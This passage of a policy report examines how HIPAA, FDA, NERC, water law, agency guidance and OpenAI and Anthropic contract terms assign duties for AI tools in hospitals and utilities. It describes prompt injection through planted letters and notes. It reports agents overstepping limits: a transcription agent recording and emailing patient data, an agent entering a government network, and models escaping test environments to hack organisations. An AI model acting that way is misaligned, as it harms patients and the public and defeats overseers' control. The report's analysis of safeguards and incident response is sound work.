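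| Vendor's product on a cloud platform that keeps prompts from the developer | vendor and platform provider |
| Open-weight model on the hospital's own machines | none, unless a contractor can access the data |
| A nurse's personal account with a public chatbot | none; the upload is normally a violation by the hospital |

In the second and third arrangements, the developer has no HIPAA duties, even though its training still affects whether a forged letter can mislead the model. This is reasonable for a privacy law, since the developer holds no patient data, but it means HIPAA gives the hospital no way to ask the developer about prompt injection.

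### What the agreement covers

A business associate agreement must state how the supplier may use patient data, and forbid other uses unless the law requires them. The supplier must protect the data, hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions, and report any unauthorised use or disclosure it learns of. It must give HHS access to its records and, if feasible, return or destroy the data when the contract ends. The hospital must be able to end the contract if the supplier violates an important term.

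A supplier therefore can't simply train its general model on a hospital's records for its own benefit. But the agreement may let it remove identifying details, and HIPAA doesn't protect properly de-identified data. A hospital concerned about training should check the agreement for permission to de-identify data as well as for the word "training".

HIPAA's Security Rule also binds hospitals and business associates directly, so HHS can penalise a vendor for poor security even if the agreement is vague. Both must assess the risks to electronic records, control access and log activity in their systems. The rule long predates language models, but its duty to assess risks is broad enough to include planted instructions.

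The required terms leave out much of what a hospital needs to know about a model. The supplier does not have to share the results of prompt injection tests, announce new model versions or promise its engineers' help during an incident. A hospital can negotiate for all of this, though a small one may not get it.

### Who tells the patients

The hospital must notify patients after a breach, even when the supplier caused it. It may have the supplier send the letters, but it remains responsible for them. The hospital must also tell HHS, and the news media if the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state. Under HIPAA, an unauthorised disclosure of unencrypted data counts as a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the data was compromised.

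Each party must act without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. A developer that is a subcontractor tells the vendor, the vendor tells the hospital, and the hospital tells the patients. If each took the full 60 days, patients could wait 180 days after the developer's discovery. The real limit can be shorter, because a hospital is treated as knowing what a supplier knows if the supplier legally acts as its agent. (This is the lawyers' sense of "agent", which depends mostly on how far the hospital controls the supplier's work.)

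Serviceaide sent letters to Catholic Health's patients 175 days after it learned that their data was exposed. When only a vendor and a hospital are involved, each has up to 60 days to give notice, for a total of 120 days. Whether the delay broke the rule depends on when each party legally discovered the breach, but a hospital could avoid that dispute by requiring its vendor to notify it within a few days.

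In the forged-letter attack on the hypothetical hospital assistant, the hospital would have to tell the second patient that a stranger had read her diagnoses. The vendor would have to report the disclosure once it learned of it. The developer might never learn of the disclosure, because its servers would have processed a request that appeared normal.

### The proposed Security Rule

HHS proposed a major revision of the Security Rule in January 2025. The existing rule lets an organisation replace some safeguards, including encryption, if it documents why they are not reasonable in its circumstances. The revision would make nearly all safeguards mandatory and add multi-factor authentication. Business associates would have to verify their technical protections in writing every year. HHS also wrote that organisations using AI should include it in their risk assessments.

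A business associate would have to tell the hospital within 24 hours of activating its contingency plan. That would help in an outage but would do little about an assistant that leaks records while working normally. The 36-hour rule for American banks has the same gap.

The federal regulatory agenda listed May 2026 as the target date for a final rule. The proposal allowed about 240 days from publication for compliance, so even if the rule were issued on time, the old requirements would apply until roughly the end of 2026. HHS estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion, and hospital groups objected strongly. A hospital signing a three-year contract now should plan for both the current and the proposed requirements.

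### Which tools count as medical devices?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some software for diagnosing or treating disease. Since March 2023, American law has put security duties on anyone who applies to sell a "cyber device", roughly a device with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must give the FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. It must also have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and it must supply patches, as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks.

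The manufacturer has these duties whichever hospital buys the device. A company that builds a device on someone else's model can't refer the FDA to the model's developer. It also can't fix prompt injection with a patch, so it would have to rely on limiting what a misled model can do.

Many hospital tools fall outside these rules. In 2016 Congress excluded software for administration, most software for keeping records, and some software that advises clinicians. Advice is excluded only if clinicians can check the reasons for it themselves and the software does not analyse medical images or signals. Typical tools sort like this:

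| Tool | Device security duties for its maker? |
| --- | --- |
| Networked software that looks for strokes on brain scans | yes, for applications since March 2023 |
| Program that suggests a drug and shows the doctor its reasons | often no |
| AI scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the notes | normally no |
| Assistant that drafts replies and books appointments | normally no |
| Agent that prepares bills | no |

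The booking assistant could become a medical device if its vendor sold it as a way to judge how urgently patients need care (EU law separately treats emergency triage tools as high-risk). Otherwise, its maker has no duties to the FDA, even if the assistant can access every record in the hospital. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) finds no national policy or governance structure for AI that is not a device, and describes the powers of HHS's civil rights office and the Federal Trade Commission as inadequate to fill the gap.

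*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, because buyers can't easily find flaws in an opaque model. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approaches and avoid monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. That objection is reasonable for low-risk devices, but a new device framework would not cover AI scribes or booking assistants.

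### The uninvited transcription tool

On 23 September 2024, an AI transcription tool called Otter.ai joined a video meeting of liver specialists at an Ontario hospital, which had not approved the tool. It recorded their discussion of seven patients, then emailed a summary and access to the transcript to 65 people. The material included names, diagnoses and treatment. The disclosure happened without an attack on the hospital.

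The tool belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. The letter in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) identifies two access failures: the physician had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser never removed him from the invitation after he left. Fifteen months after leaving, he installed Otter.ai on his own device, and it found the meeting in his personal calendar and joined without him.

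In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, Scassa describes the tool as the physician's AI agent. That seems right, because it found the meeting, recorded it and distributed the results without further instructions. A human former colleague who still had the outdated invitation would probably have ignored it.

The hospital reported the breach on 17 December 2024, 85 days after the meeting, and wrote that day to the five patients who were still alive. The commissioner's office replied in October 2025 with recommendations that went beyond the hospital's own repairs:

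| Problem | What the hospital did | What the commissioner's office asked for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The former physician kept his invitation | cancelled the invitation that the tool used | an audit to ensure that access, including calendar invitations, ends when people leave |
| The tool joined unnoticed | blocked such tools on its network; told staff to check participant lists | a virtual lobby where the host approves each participant |
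| Recipients had copies | asked them to delete the email; 53 confirmed deletion or said they never received it | deletion from the hospital accounts of the other 12, who had apparently left, and follow-up on any outside accounts |
| Otter.ai might have a copy | told the physician to request deletion; he did not respond | a formal request from the hospital itself |

The lobby is probably the most useful of these measures. The network block works only on site, and this tool ran from a former employee's account. Better training would not have reached him either, though it might have prompted someone in the meeting to question the extra participant.

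In the letter, the commissioner told the hospital to ask Otter.ai to delete the patients' information, and to contact such companies itself after any similar breach, but asked nothing of Otter.ai directly. More than a year after the meeting, the hospital had no confirmation that the recording had been deleted. Otter.ai could have made such an accident less likely, for example by having the tool prompt its user before it joined each meeting or emailed everyone invited. But it had no contract with the hospital, and Ontario's health privacy law puts the main duties on the "custodian" of the records, here the hospital. HIPAA would probably lead to a similar result, because Otter.ai was working for the physician and so was not the hospital's business associate.

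Hospitals in Ontario also remain answerable when a supplier they chose fails. In 2023, a service provider shared by five hospitals was hit with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. *Hospital cyberattack investigation complete, no formal review needed* (Dissent, 2025) reports that the commissioner found the hospitals had acted adequately but had not notified affected patients as the law required.

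On 28 January 2026 Ontario's commissioner published guidance on AI scribes, with a checklist. The guidance is for organisations that hold health records and covers developing, buying and using scribes, according to DWW's *New guidance released on use of AI scribes by health information custodians*. Aird & Berlis' *The rise of AI scribes* describes it as non-binding and notes that British Columbia's commissioner released similar guidance the same day. The Ontario office's 2025 letter had already set out what it expects of a hospital's AI governance, including a committee, ongoing testing, human oversight and contractual safeguards. These measures suit a scribe that a hospital buys, but they would not have stopped an outsider's tool from joining the meeting.

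### How common are unapproved agents?

In a survey of 250 American officials responsible for health security and AI strategy, 72% said AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal IT approval, which suggests that unapproved tools are widespread (Bettelheim, 2026, *Health care's emerging risk*). Among the organisations surveyed, 28% used agents regularly and another 44% were testing them.

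Imprivata, which sponsored the survey, sells digital security to hospitals and benefits if they worry about access. The 72% also combines simple tools with agents and does not measure how many are unapproved, so a respondent could have answered yes because of one pharmacist's note-taking app. The figure supports the claim that hospitals often lose track of AI, but not the claim that most hospital agents are unauthorised.

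Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, recommends credentials that let an agent do one task for a limited time. This is sound advice, but a hospital can issue such credentials only to agents it knows about.

### The standoff over agents

Hospitals and the developers of the most capable models, often called frontier laboratories, are now arguing over agents that the hospitals do know about. Brian Anderson heads the Coalition for Health AI, an American group whose members include hospitals and technology companies. In October 2026 he described a "standoff" between health systems and frontier laboratories over who will control the agents and be responsible for them (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

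Hospitals start from existing law. Anderson says that in most American states the health care provider is liable when something goes wrong with a patient, whether or not it was using AI. That liability is easier to accept when a clinician reads an AI's draft before sending it than when an agent acts alone for reasons nobody at the hospital can reconstruct. Hospitals also fear that an agent could "go rogue", leave their protected systems and expose patients' records. An incident outside hospitals makes that fear harder to dismiss. Bettelheim cites a Cloud Security Alliance account of an OpenAI agent that got into non-public parts of an Australian government network while researching health spending.

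A developer can reply that the hospital makes most of the decisions that determine whether a model's mistake harms a patient. The hospital chooses the task, grants the permissions and decides whether anyone approves the agent's actions. The same model may draft letters at one hospital and change prescriptions at another, and the developer may not know which. If it had to answer for every use, it might reasonably refuse the riskier ones or charge all its customers for them. Existing law gives this argument some support. Alaap Shah, a health lawyer interviewed in PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), points out that older laws, including those on privacy, contracts and professional duties, still apply to AI even though legislators did not write them for it.

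Each side's argument is convincing about what that side cannot control, and less convincing about the rest. A hospital can't blame the model entirely if it gave an agent permanent access to every record, nor can an AI developer treat the hospital as fully in charge when the developer hosts the agent, updates it without notice and holds the only complete log. Responsibility is hard to assign when an agent goes beyond its instructions in a way that neither side foresaw.

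Privacy makes the dispute harder to settle. A developer can investigate an agent's behaviour properly only if it keeps prompts and logs for a while, but hospitals want suppliers to delete patient data promptly. A hospital that insists on immediate deletion may therefore lose the evidence that the developer's model was at fault. Keeping the logs on the hospital's systems and sharing them after an incident would help, if the product can export them.

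Anderson said that Utah was considering shared liability, and that Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, had bought malpractice insurance. He thought this might mean that more technology companies would accept part of the risk. But one insured company is weak evidence, and Doctronic sells a specific medical service, which is much easier to insure than a general-purpose model. The coalition also set up a security group in August to write playbooks on using frontier models and defending against them, according to Hughes (2026), in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*.

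### The doctors' proposal

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' group, published its own division of duties in a brief on 29 October. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the brief gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm to patients. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against harm from AI when they do not control much of how it is developed and deployed. As Tanner describes it, the AMA would hold accountable the party best able to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm.

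Under that principle, the application vendor would be the first to answer for the forged letter, because it had the best chance to stop the attack. The hospital would also answer for it if it had granted access against the vendor's advice. The clinician would not be responsible, because they never saw the booking. This division is sensible and more useful than blaming one party for every failure.

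*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that set who covers whose losses. A vendor could undo the AMA's division of liability by using these clauses to pass its share back to its customers.

In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors.

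The AMA represents doctors, and its proposals would move costs from them to others. Its argument about compulsory tools is still strong, because a doctor who cannot refuse a product or check its inputs has little chance to prevent harm. The case for protecting doctors is weaker when they chose the tool and ignored an obvious error. The proposals also focus on injuries from clinical AI, so they help less when an office agent leaks records without affecting anyone's treatment. For such leaks, an American hospital still has to rely mainly on HIPAA and the contract terms it can negotiate.

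## What are utilities told to do, and what must their suppliers do?

Governments give electricity and water companies detailed advice about AI, but nearly all of it is voluntary. In the United States, binding cybersecurity standards cover the high-voltage grid in some detail, while the rules for water are much more limited. Both apply to utilities and not to their suppliers, so a model developer usually has duties to a utility only if a contract creates them.

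The advice matters most for operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches.

### When a wrong action moves equipment

Unlike a data leak, a wrong command in OT can directly damage equipment or injure someone. If software stops a large water pump too abruptly, a pressure wave can burst the pipe. If the pressure then drops far enough, dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks, and the utility may have to tell thousands of households to boil their water. Relief valves and simple safety circuits prevent many such accidents, but when a pipe does burst, the utility has to repair it as well as correct the software.

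Utilities also can't fix flaws in OT as quickly as in office software. A controller may stay in service for 20 years, long after its maker stops issuing patches, and engineers often have to wait for planned maintenance to restart it. They test each patch first, because a patch that slows a controller down can do as much harm as the flaw it fixes. An AI developer, by contrast, can replace a hosted model overnight, and an engineer who had spent three months testing the old version would have to start again.

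A model in a distant data centre may take several seconds to answer. That is fast enough for planning when to fill a reservoir, but too slow for a switch that must cut power to a damaged line in a fraction of a second.

### What operators should do

The most specific official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote with agencies from six other countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate. According to CISA and its partners, AI used close to the equipment is typically a predictive model, which might use sensor readings to warn that a generator is wearing out. Language models are typically used in the business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

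The agencies want operators to ask first whether they need AI, since an established technology may be enough. An operator that goes ahead should test the system away from live equipment, keep an inventory of its AI components and log their inputs and outputs. It should send data from the OT network to the AI system instead of giving that system a permanent connection into the network. Staff should keep practising manual operation so that they can take over when the AI fails.

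Operators should also compare a tool's false alarm rate with how often real faults occur. Suppose a tool checks a pump 1,000 times and only one check comes before a real fault. If the tool gives a false alarm in 1% of the other 999 checks, staff get about ten false alarms for one true one. They may well start to ignore all the alarms, and having a person check them would then give no protection.

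CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). They also write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning physical safety, but they don't specify whether those humans work for the utility, the equipment maker or the AI supplier. The agencies say the parties should define their roles among themselves, as cloud customers and suppliers do.

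### What operators should demand of suppliers

Most of the advice about suppliers concerns OT vendors, the companies that make controllers and the software around them. Some of their devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. The agencies tell operators to ask for the following:

| Demand | Use to the utility |
| --- | --- |
| A contract that obliges the vendor to describe every AI feature | shows what the device can do without an operator |
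| A list of software components, and where any model runs | shows which other companies are involved |
| Notice if the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action | lets the utility restrict the tool before an accident |
| A policy on how the vendor uses plant data | keeps network diagrams and sensor readings out of training data |
| Operation on the utility's premises, or without constant internet access | removes a route for attackers and keeps the tool running in an outage |
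| A way for the operator to switch AI features off | lets the utility act without waiting for the vendor |

The duty to give notice is probably the most valuable. It covers any sign that the AI can act wrongly, so a vendor would have to report a successful prompt injection even if it did not consider injection a vulnerability in the usual sense. The off switch is nearly as valuable because it is the only item that works even if the vendor does nothing.

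But utilities can only ask their suppliers for these things. The guidance is voluntary, like the Homeland Security framework, and a small water company has little power to make a large equipment maker accept such terms. The utility's demands go to the OT vendor, which would have to get the answers from the model developer. CISA thanks BP, five technology and security companies and some unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations for contributing to the guidance. None of the named companies is a leading model developer.

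### Low-risk tasks only

The advice on AI agents is stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the same guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), was last modified in September and keeps that limit.

The agencies say in the same guidance that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and support "mission-critical capabilities". They also give a good deal of advice about high-impact actions, so they apparently don't expect every organisation to keep to low-risk tasks. It is hard to measure how far utilities have gone beyond such tasks, because the agencies give no figures on agents that control equipment. If agents mostly remain in utilities' business offices, where CISA said in December 2025 they were being used, many of their tasks could still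 be low-risk. Drafting a work order for a mechanic probably qualifies, unlike opening a valve.

The guidance aims its design advice mainly at developers, its development advice at developers and vendors, and its deployment and operation advice at vendors and operators. Developers should give each agent its own verifiable identity and build in points where people can interrupt it. Vendors and operators should start with narrow access and widen it only as they learn how the agent behaves. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

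The agencies suggest separating roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so that the agent that reads outside text is not the one that acts. This suits OT especially well. A sentence planted in a maintenance report could mislead the Reader, but the Reader has no access to the pumps.

Another recommendation, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, is that agents stop and call a person when they are uncertain. This needs adapting for utilities because the guidance covers office IT, where stopping is usually safe. In a water plant, the pumps often have to keep running when the agent stops, so something else has to take over at once. CISA therefore asks operators to have a mechanism that returns control to ordinary automation or to staff.

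### Who detects, stops and reports?

In October 2026 three American agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for handling agents that exceed their instructions, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST is the national standards institute, and the NSA is an intelligence agency that also works on cybersecurity. "Super intelligence" means AI here, as it does in the OCC's framework. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the practices followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

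NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, and add that the practices "may also apply to deployers". The NSA (2026) went further in its announcement and urged every organisation that uses such systems to adopt them. A utility could do so, but if a supplier hosts its agent it cannot carry out all five stages alone. The last column of this table is a practical division for that case, which the agencies do not themselves set out:

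| Stage | Practices | Who could do it for a hosted agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | technical controls; trained staff | supplier for the agent, utility for its plant |
| Detect | watch for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitoring | supplier sees the agent's steps, utility sees the equipment |
| Respond | keep and analyse evidence; shut down undesired activity | supplier holds most of the logs; either can cut the connection |
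| Recover | strengthen containment before restarting | both, with the utility deciding when to reconnect |
| Report | tell affected parties, the government and the public | supplier warns the utility, utility warns its customers |

According to Johnson, the agencies want executives at AI companies to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. That makes sense for a training run, but a utility's night-shift operator must be able to disconnect an agent without first finding an executive. An executive could reasonably decide when to reconnect it.

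NIST, NSA and CISA count an AI agent's unauthorized manipulation of physical equipment as an incident only if nobody instructed the agent to do it. They treat an attacker's planted text as an instruction, so a prompt injection does not count as the primary cause of such an incident. This distinction is useful to researchers, because a hijacked agent needs a different repair from one that acted without instruction. It is much less useful to an engineer who sees a valve open unexpectedly and cannot yet know why, so a utility should use one emergency plan for both.

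Two of the detailed recommendations matter even to a utility that uses no agents. Organisations that run agents should expect them to find and exploit weaknesses often, and old OT equipment has many. These organisations should also give outsiders a way to report incidents, so that a power company would know whom to contact if a developer's test agent entered its network. Attackers' agents are a separate problem, because a utility has no contract or reporting channel with the attackers. CISA has issued guidance on defending against AI-driven attacks, according to Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

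### Binding rules for the grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the bulk power system, roughly the larger power stations and the high-voltage network. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards mostly don't cover the local lines that bring power to homes.

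NERC's main cybersecurity standards apply to AI as they do to other software. They usually cover a system if its failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. They would almost certainly cover an agent that operates switches at a large substation, but may not cover software that predicts next month's maintenance.

The supply-chain standard, CIP-013, requires grid companies to plan for supplier risks when they buy their more important control systems. The plan must cover, among other things, how suppliers will report incidents, disclose known vulnerabilities and help the grid company respond. That seems to be much of what a utility needs from an AI supplier, but the standard expressly excludes the actual contract terms and whether the supplier keeps to them. A grid company can comply by asking for notice of vulnerabilities, even if the supplier refuses to promise it.

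Other standards require grid companies to control suppliers' remote access and to review new security patches for these systems at least every 35 days. The companies must then apply each relevant patch or plan another way to reduce the risk, and they must approve and record changes to installed software. These rules suit software that runs on the company's own machines. When a developer updates a hosted model, there may be no patch to review, and the company's list of installed software may show no change.

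None of these standards binds the model developer. When FERC ordered the supply-chain standard in 2016, it told NERC to put duties only on grid companies, not directly on suppliers, because federal law gives FERC no authority over suppliers. In September 2025 FERC told NERC to strengthen the supply-chain rules, but stronger rules could only make grid companies ask their suppliers better questions.

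### Thinner rules for water

American water companies have no equivalent of NERC's standards. Under a 2018 law, a water system that serves more than 3,300 people must assess its risks, including those to its computers, and write an emergency plan. It must review both every five years and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it has done so. The law does not prescribe particular protections or supplier commitments. About four fifths of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, so they are exempt.

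The EPA tried to go further in March 2023 by telling states to check cybersecurity during their regular water system inspections. Three states and two water associations sued, a federal court suspended the policy in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. Some states have their own rules. Even the modest federal duties have proved hard to enforce. In May 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September violated basic requirements of the 2018 law.

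Water companies get advice from WaterISAC, the sector's information-sharing centre. Its *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) passed on the OT guidance one day after it appeared and added that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems. A company that reads this warning and does nothing about AI until its next five-yearly review has probably broken no federal rule.

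### A tool that sets pumps

Suppose a water company serving 40,000 people buys a tool that plans when its pumps should fill a reservoir. An application vendor built the tool on another company's language model. The tool reads tank levels, pressure, electricity prices and mechanics' notes. At first it can only advise. It might suggest running one pump at 80% of full speed from 1 to 5 a.m., and an operator decides whether to do it.

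A line planted in a mechanic's note could still produce bad advice. But the operator can check the plan against the tank's gauge, and the tool cannot start a pump. CISA and its partners advise putting such recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes.

A year later the company lets the tool send commands, because nobody wants to approve pump settings at three in the morning. CISA urges caution with systems of this kind because a problem can grow before operators notice it. Applying the official advice to both versions gives roughly this:

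| Task | Tool that only advises | Tool that sends commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility: access | export data one way | allow commands only to named pumps, through a controlled connection |
| Utility: oversight | an operator approves each plan | an operator can interrupt at any time and approves unusual changes |
| Utility: physical limits | check advice against other sensors | enforce limits on pressure and speed in a separate controller |
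| Utility: failure | ignore the tool and plan by hand | return to ordinary automation without stopping the pumps |
| Vendor | explain the advice; report known errors | also test response times, log every command and warn before updates |
| Model developer | whatever its contract with the vendor requires | the same, unless the vendor renegotiates |

The separate controller matters most. If it refuses any command that would raise the pressure too far or stop a pump too quickly, a misled model can still waste electricity or leave the reservoir half empty but should not be able to burst a main. The utility can set those limits without understanding the model, and it should set them itself because the safe pressure depends on the age and condition of its pipes, which the developer has no way to know.

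When a utility moves a model from giving advice to issuing commands, the model could do far more damage, yet the developer's duties stay the same and the developer may not know about the change. The vendor should therefore have to approve the change, and tell the developer if the developer's terms restrict such uses.

American water law also requires little in response. The company should revise its risk assessment if the new tool makes that necessary, but it needs no prior approval, and its next certification could be years away. If the same tool controlled cooling pumps at a large enough power station, it would probably meet NERC's 15-minute test, and the grid standards would then apply. In the EU, NIS2 would cover the water company in both cases, and the ability to send commands could put the tool in the AI Act's high-risk class.

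### The case for federal support

Industry groups argue that utilities cannot meet these demands alone. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, draws on four discussions with nearly 70 people from infrastructure companies, government and the security industry. It makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic cybersecurity, AI-enabled defences for OT, and keeping services running during disruptions. The coalition argues that attackers already use AI to find flaws and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond.

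Some of the coalition's founders sell OT security products and would gain from federal money for AI-enabled defences, but the case for support is still good. A burst main or a poisoned supply harms people who had no part in choosing the software, and a town with three water engineers can't test a language model, no matter how strictly the law requires it. Giving the town more duties without money or expert help would mostly produce paperwork.

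The money seems best spent on helping utilities keep services running. Spare controllers, working manual valves and staff who know how to use them help after any failure, whether an attacker, an AI agent or a storm caused it. They also don't depend on what the developer chooses to disclose.

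## What do contracts with AI suppliers promise?

Laws and supervisors leave many of a model developer's duties to its contracts. In their standard contracts, OpenAI and Anthropic promise to secure their own systems, to report breaches, and not to train on a business customer's content without permission. But neither promises that its models will resist planted instructions, and both usually limit what a customer can recover to the fees it paid in the past year.

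Standard terms are the ones a supplier publishes and most customers accept unchanged. Large customers often negotiate better terms, but these are mostly secret. Disputes rarely become public either, because both companies' standard terms require private arbitration.

### Two developers' standard terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that use its models directly or build products on them. ConductAtlas, an archive that tracks companies' terms, dates them to June 2025. OpenAI's main services agreement is dated 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by late October. OpenAI's May 2025 edition and an April 2026 version for federal agencies contain nearly the same clauses on security and liability.

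Both companies add a data processing addendum, which sets out how they handle personal data. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) took effect in February 2025, and the one from OpenAI (2025) in January 2026. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add rules for particular products. Together the documents compare like this:

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
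| Training on customers' content | not allowed | only if the customer explicitly agrees |
| Deletion after the contract ends | within 30 days, except for legal duties, disputes and fighting misuse | within 30 days, except for legal duties and abusive content |
| Notice of a data breach | within 48 hours of learning of it | "without undue delay" |
| Evidence of security | outside audit reports; the customer may normally audit once a year | outside audit reports; the customer may audit once a year where data protection law requires it |
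| Warranty of quality | none; the service comes "as is" | the service will match its documentation |
| An agent's actions | customer answers for all activity under its account | customer answers for what its agents do |
| Third-party claims the developer covers | intellectual property | intellectual property |
| Most the customer can normally recover | fees paid in the previous 12 months | fees paid in the previous 12 months |

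Anthropic's 48-hour notification deadline is much shorter than the 175 days Serviceaide took to write to Catholic Health's patients, but it applies only after a breach of Anthropic's own security. If a forged letter causes the hospital assistant to reveal a patient's record, nobody has broken into Anthropic's systems, so Anthropic probably has no duty to notify anyone. OpenAI's definition refers to "a breach of security" without specifying whose, which gives a customer a slightly stronger argument that such an incident counts.

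The security promises have the same limit. Anthropic lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, restricted staff access and yearly tests in which hired specialists try to break in, and will give customers a summary of the latest test on request. These measures protect the computers that run the model, but they don't stop the model from following an instruction in a letter it reads. The customer also agrees in the addendum that the listed measures are appropriate for the risks, which would make it harder to argue after a break-in that they were too weak.

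OpenAI warrants that its service will match its documentation, so how much the warranty protects a customer depends on what the documentation says. If the documentation lists prompt injection as a known risk, a successful attack is consistent with it.

### Who answers for an agent?

Under the agents section of OpenAI's service terms, the customer decides what access and authority to give its agents and is "responsible for actions they take and content they share". The customer must set appropriate limits, review the agents' actions and communications, and monitor its accounts if an agent can make payments. Customers connect outside applications at their own risk, and OpenAI is not responsible for data once it reaches a third-party application.

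This rule is fair for permissions, since OpenAI cannot know whether a bank's agent needs to add new payees. But the terms also apply it when the agent had sensible permissions and a planted instruction misled the model, which is less fair because OpenAI trained the model and the bank can't retrain it.

OpenAI's terms add further disclaimers for healthcare and finance, two industries that especially need reliable outputs. OpenAI does not offer its services for diagnosing or treating patients, and clinicians who use its healthcare product must verify its output and may not rely mainly on it. Hospitals also need a signed healthcare addendum before they send any patient data. Output from the financial product is for information only. A clinician who checks every draft can meet these terms, but they are hard to meet with an agent that books appointments before anyone has checked its output.

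### Indemnities for copyright, not for prompt injection

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims. Both developers will defend a customer against claims that the customer's permitted use of the service, or the resulting output, infringes intellectual property. If a newspaper sued a hospital because an AI-drafted leaflet copied one of the newspaper's articles, the developer would normally run the defence and pay the damages, without the usual limit on its liability.

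Neither company's indemnity covers prompt injection, a leaked medical record or a payment to a criminal. The indemnities for AI outputs that Microsoft, Google and Amazon announced in 2023 were also about copyright and similar claims. Suppliers may find copyright risk easier to accept because they chose the training data and can filter outputs that copy it. They have much less control over which files and tools a customer connects to the model.

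Even the copyright indemnity has exceptions. OpenAI doesn't cover customers who switched off or ignored its safety features, and both companies exclude many claims that arise from combining their services with other products. Application vendors combine products this way as their business, so they should read that exception closely.

Customers also indemnify developers. Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer must cover OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's applications or content. Suppose an attacker hijacks a vendor's hospital assistant, and patients sue both the vendor and OpenAI. The vendor would have to pay OpenAI's legal fees and any damages. The usual limit on liability doesn't apply to indemnities, so there is no cap on what the vendor might owe. For its own losses, the vendor could normally recover no more than a year's fees from OpenAI.

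That clause makes no exception for claims caused by OpenAI's own mistakes, though a court or arbitrator might find one. Anthropic's version is fairer. A customer must cover claims about the data it submitted, except to the extent that they arise from Anthropic breaking the law or the contract.

### A $5 million breach

A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. OpenAI and Anthropic both set it at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The general cloud agreements of Amazon, Google and Microsoft have long used similar formulas.

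Suppose a hospital group buys a service directly from OpenAI and has paid $250,000 in the past year. OpenAI fails to follow its promised security measures, and an intruder copies the records of 200,000 patients. The hospital spends $1 million on letters and credit monitoring ($5 per patient), $1.5 million on investigators and lawyers, and $2.5 million on a settlement. Its loss, L, is $5 million. If the cap is C, the uncovered part is

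L − min(L, C)

With C at $250,000, the hospital recovers at most that amount and bears the other $4.75 million, or 95% of the loss. If the hospital pays monthly and the breach happens after two months, the cap is only about $42,000, the amount it has paid so far.

Many buyers therefore ask for a separate, higher cap for data breaches, which lawyers call a super-cap. It changes the result as follows:

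| Cap | Hospital recovers at most | Hospital bears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fees paid in 12 months | $250,000 | $4.75 million |
| Five times those fees | $1.25 million | $3.75 million |
| Fixed $3 million for data breaches | $3 million | $2 million |

A contract may also exclude some kinds of loss before the cap applies. OpenAI and Anthropic both normally exclude indirect losses, meaning knock-on costs such as lost business. If OpenAI breaks its security or confidentiality promises, it lifts that exclusion but keeps the cap. Anthropic keeps both the exclusion and the cap, and its only stated exception is for indemnities. It also lists lost data among the losses it excludes.

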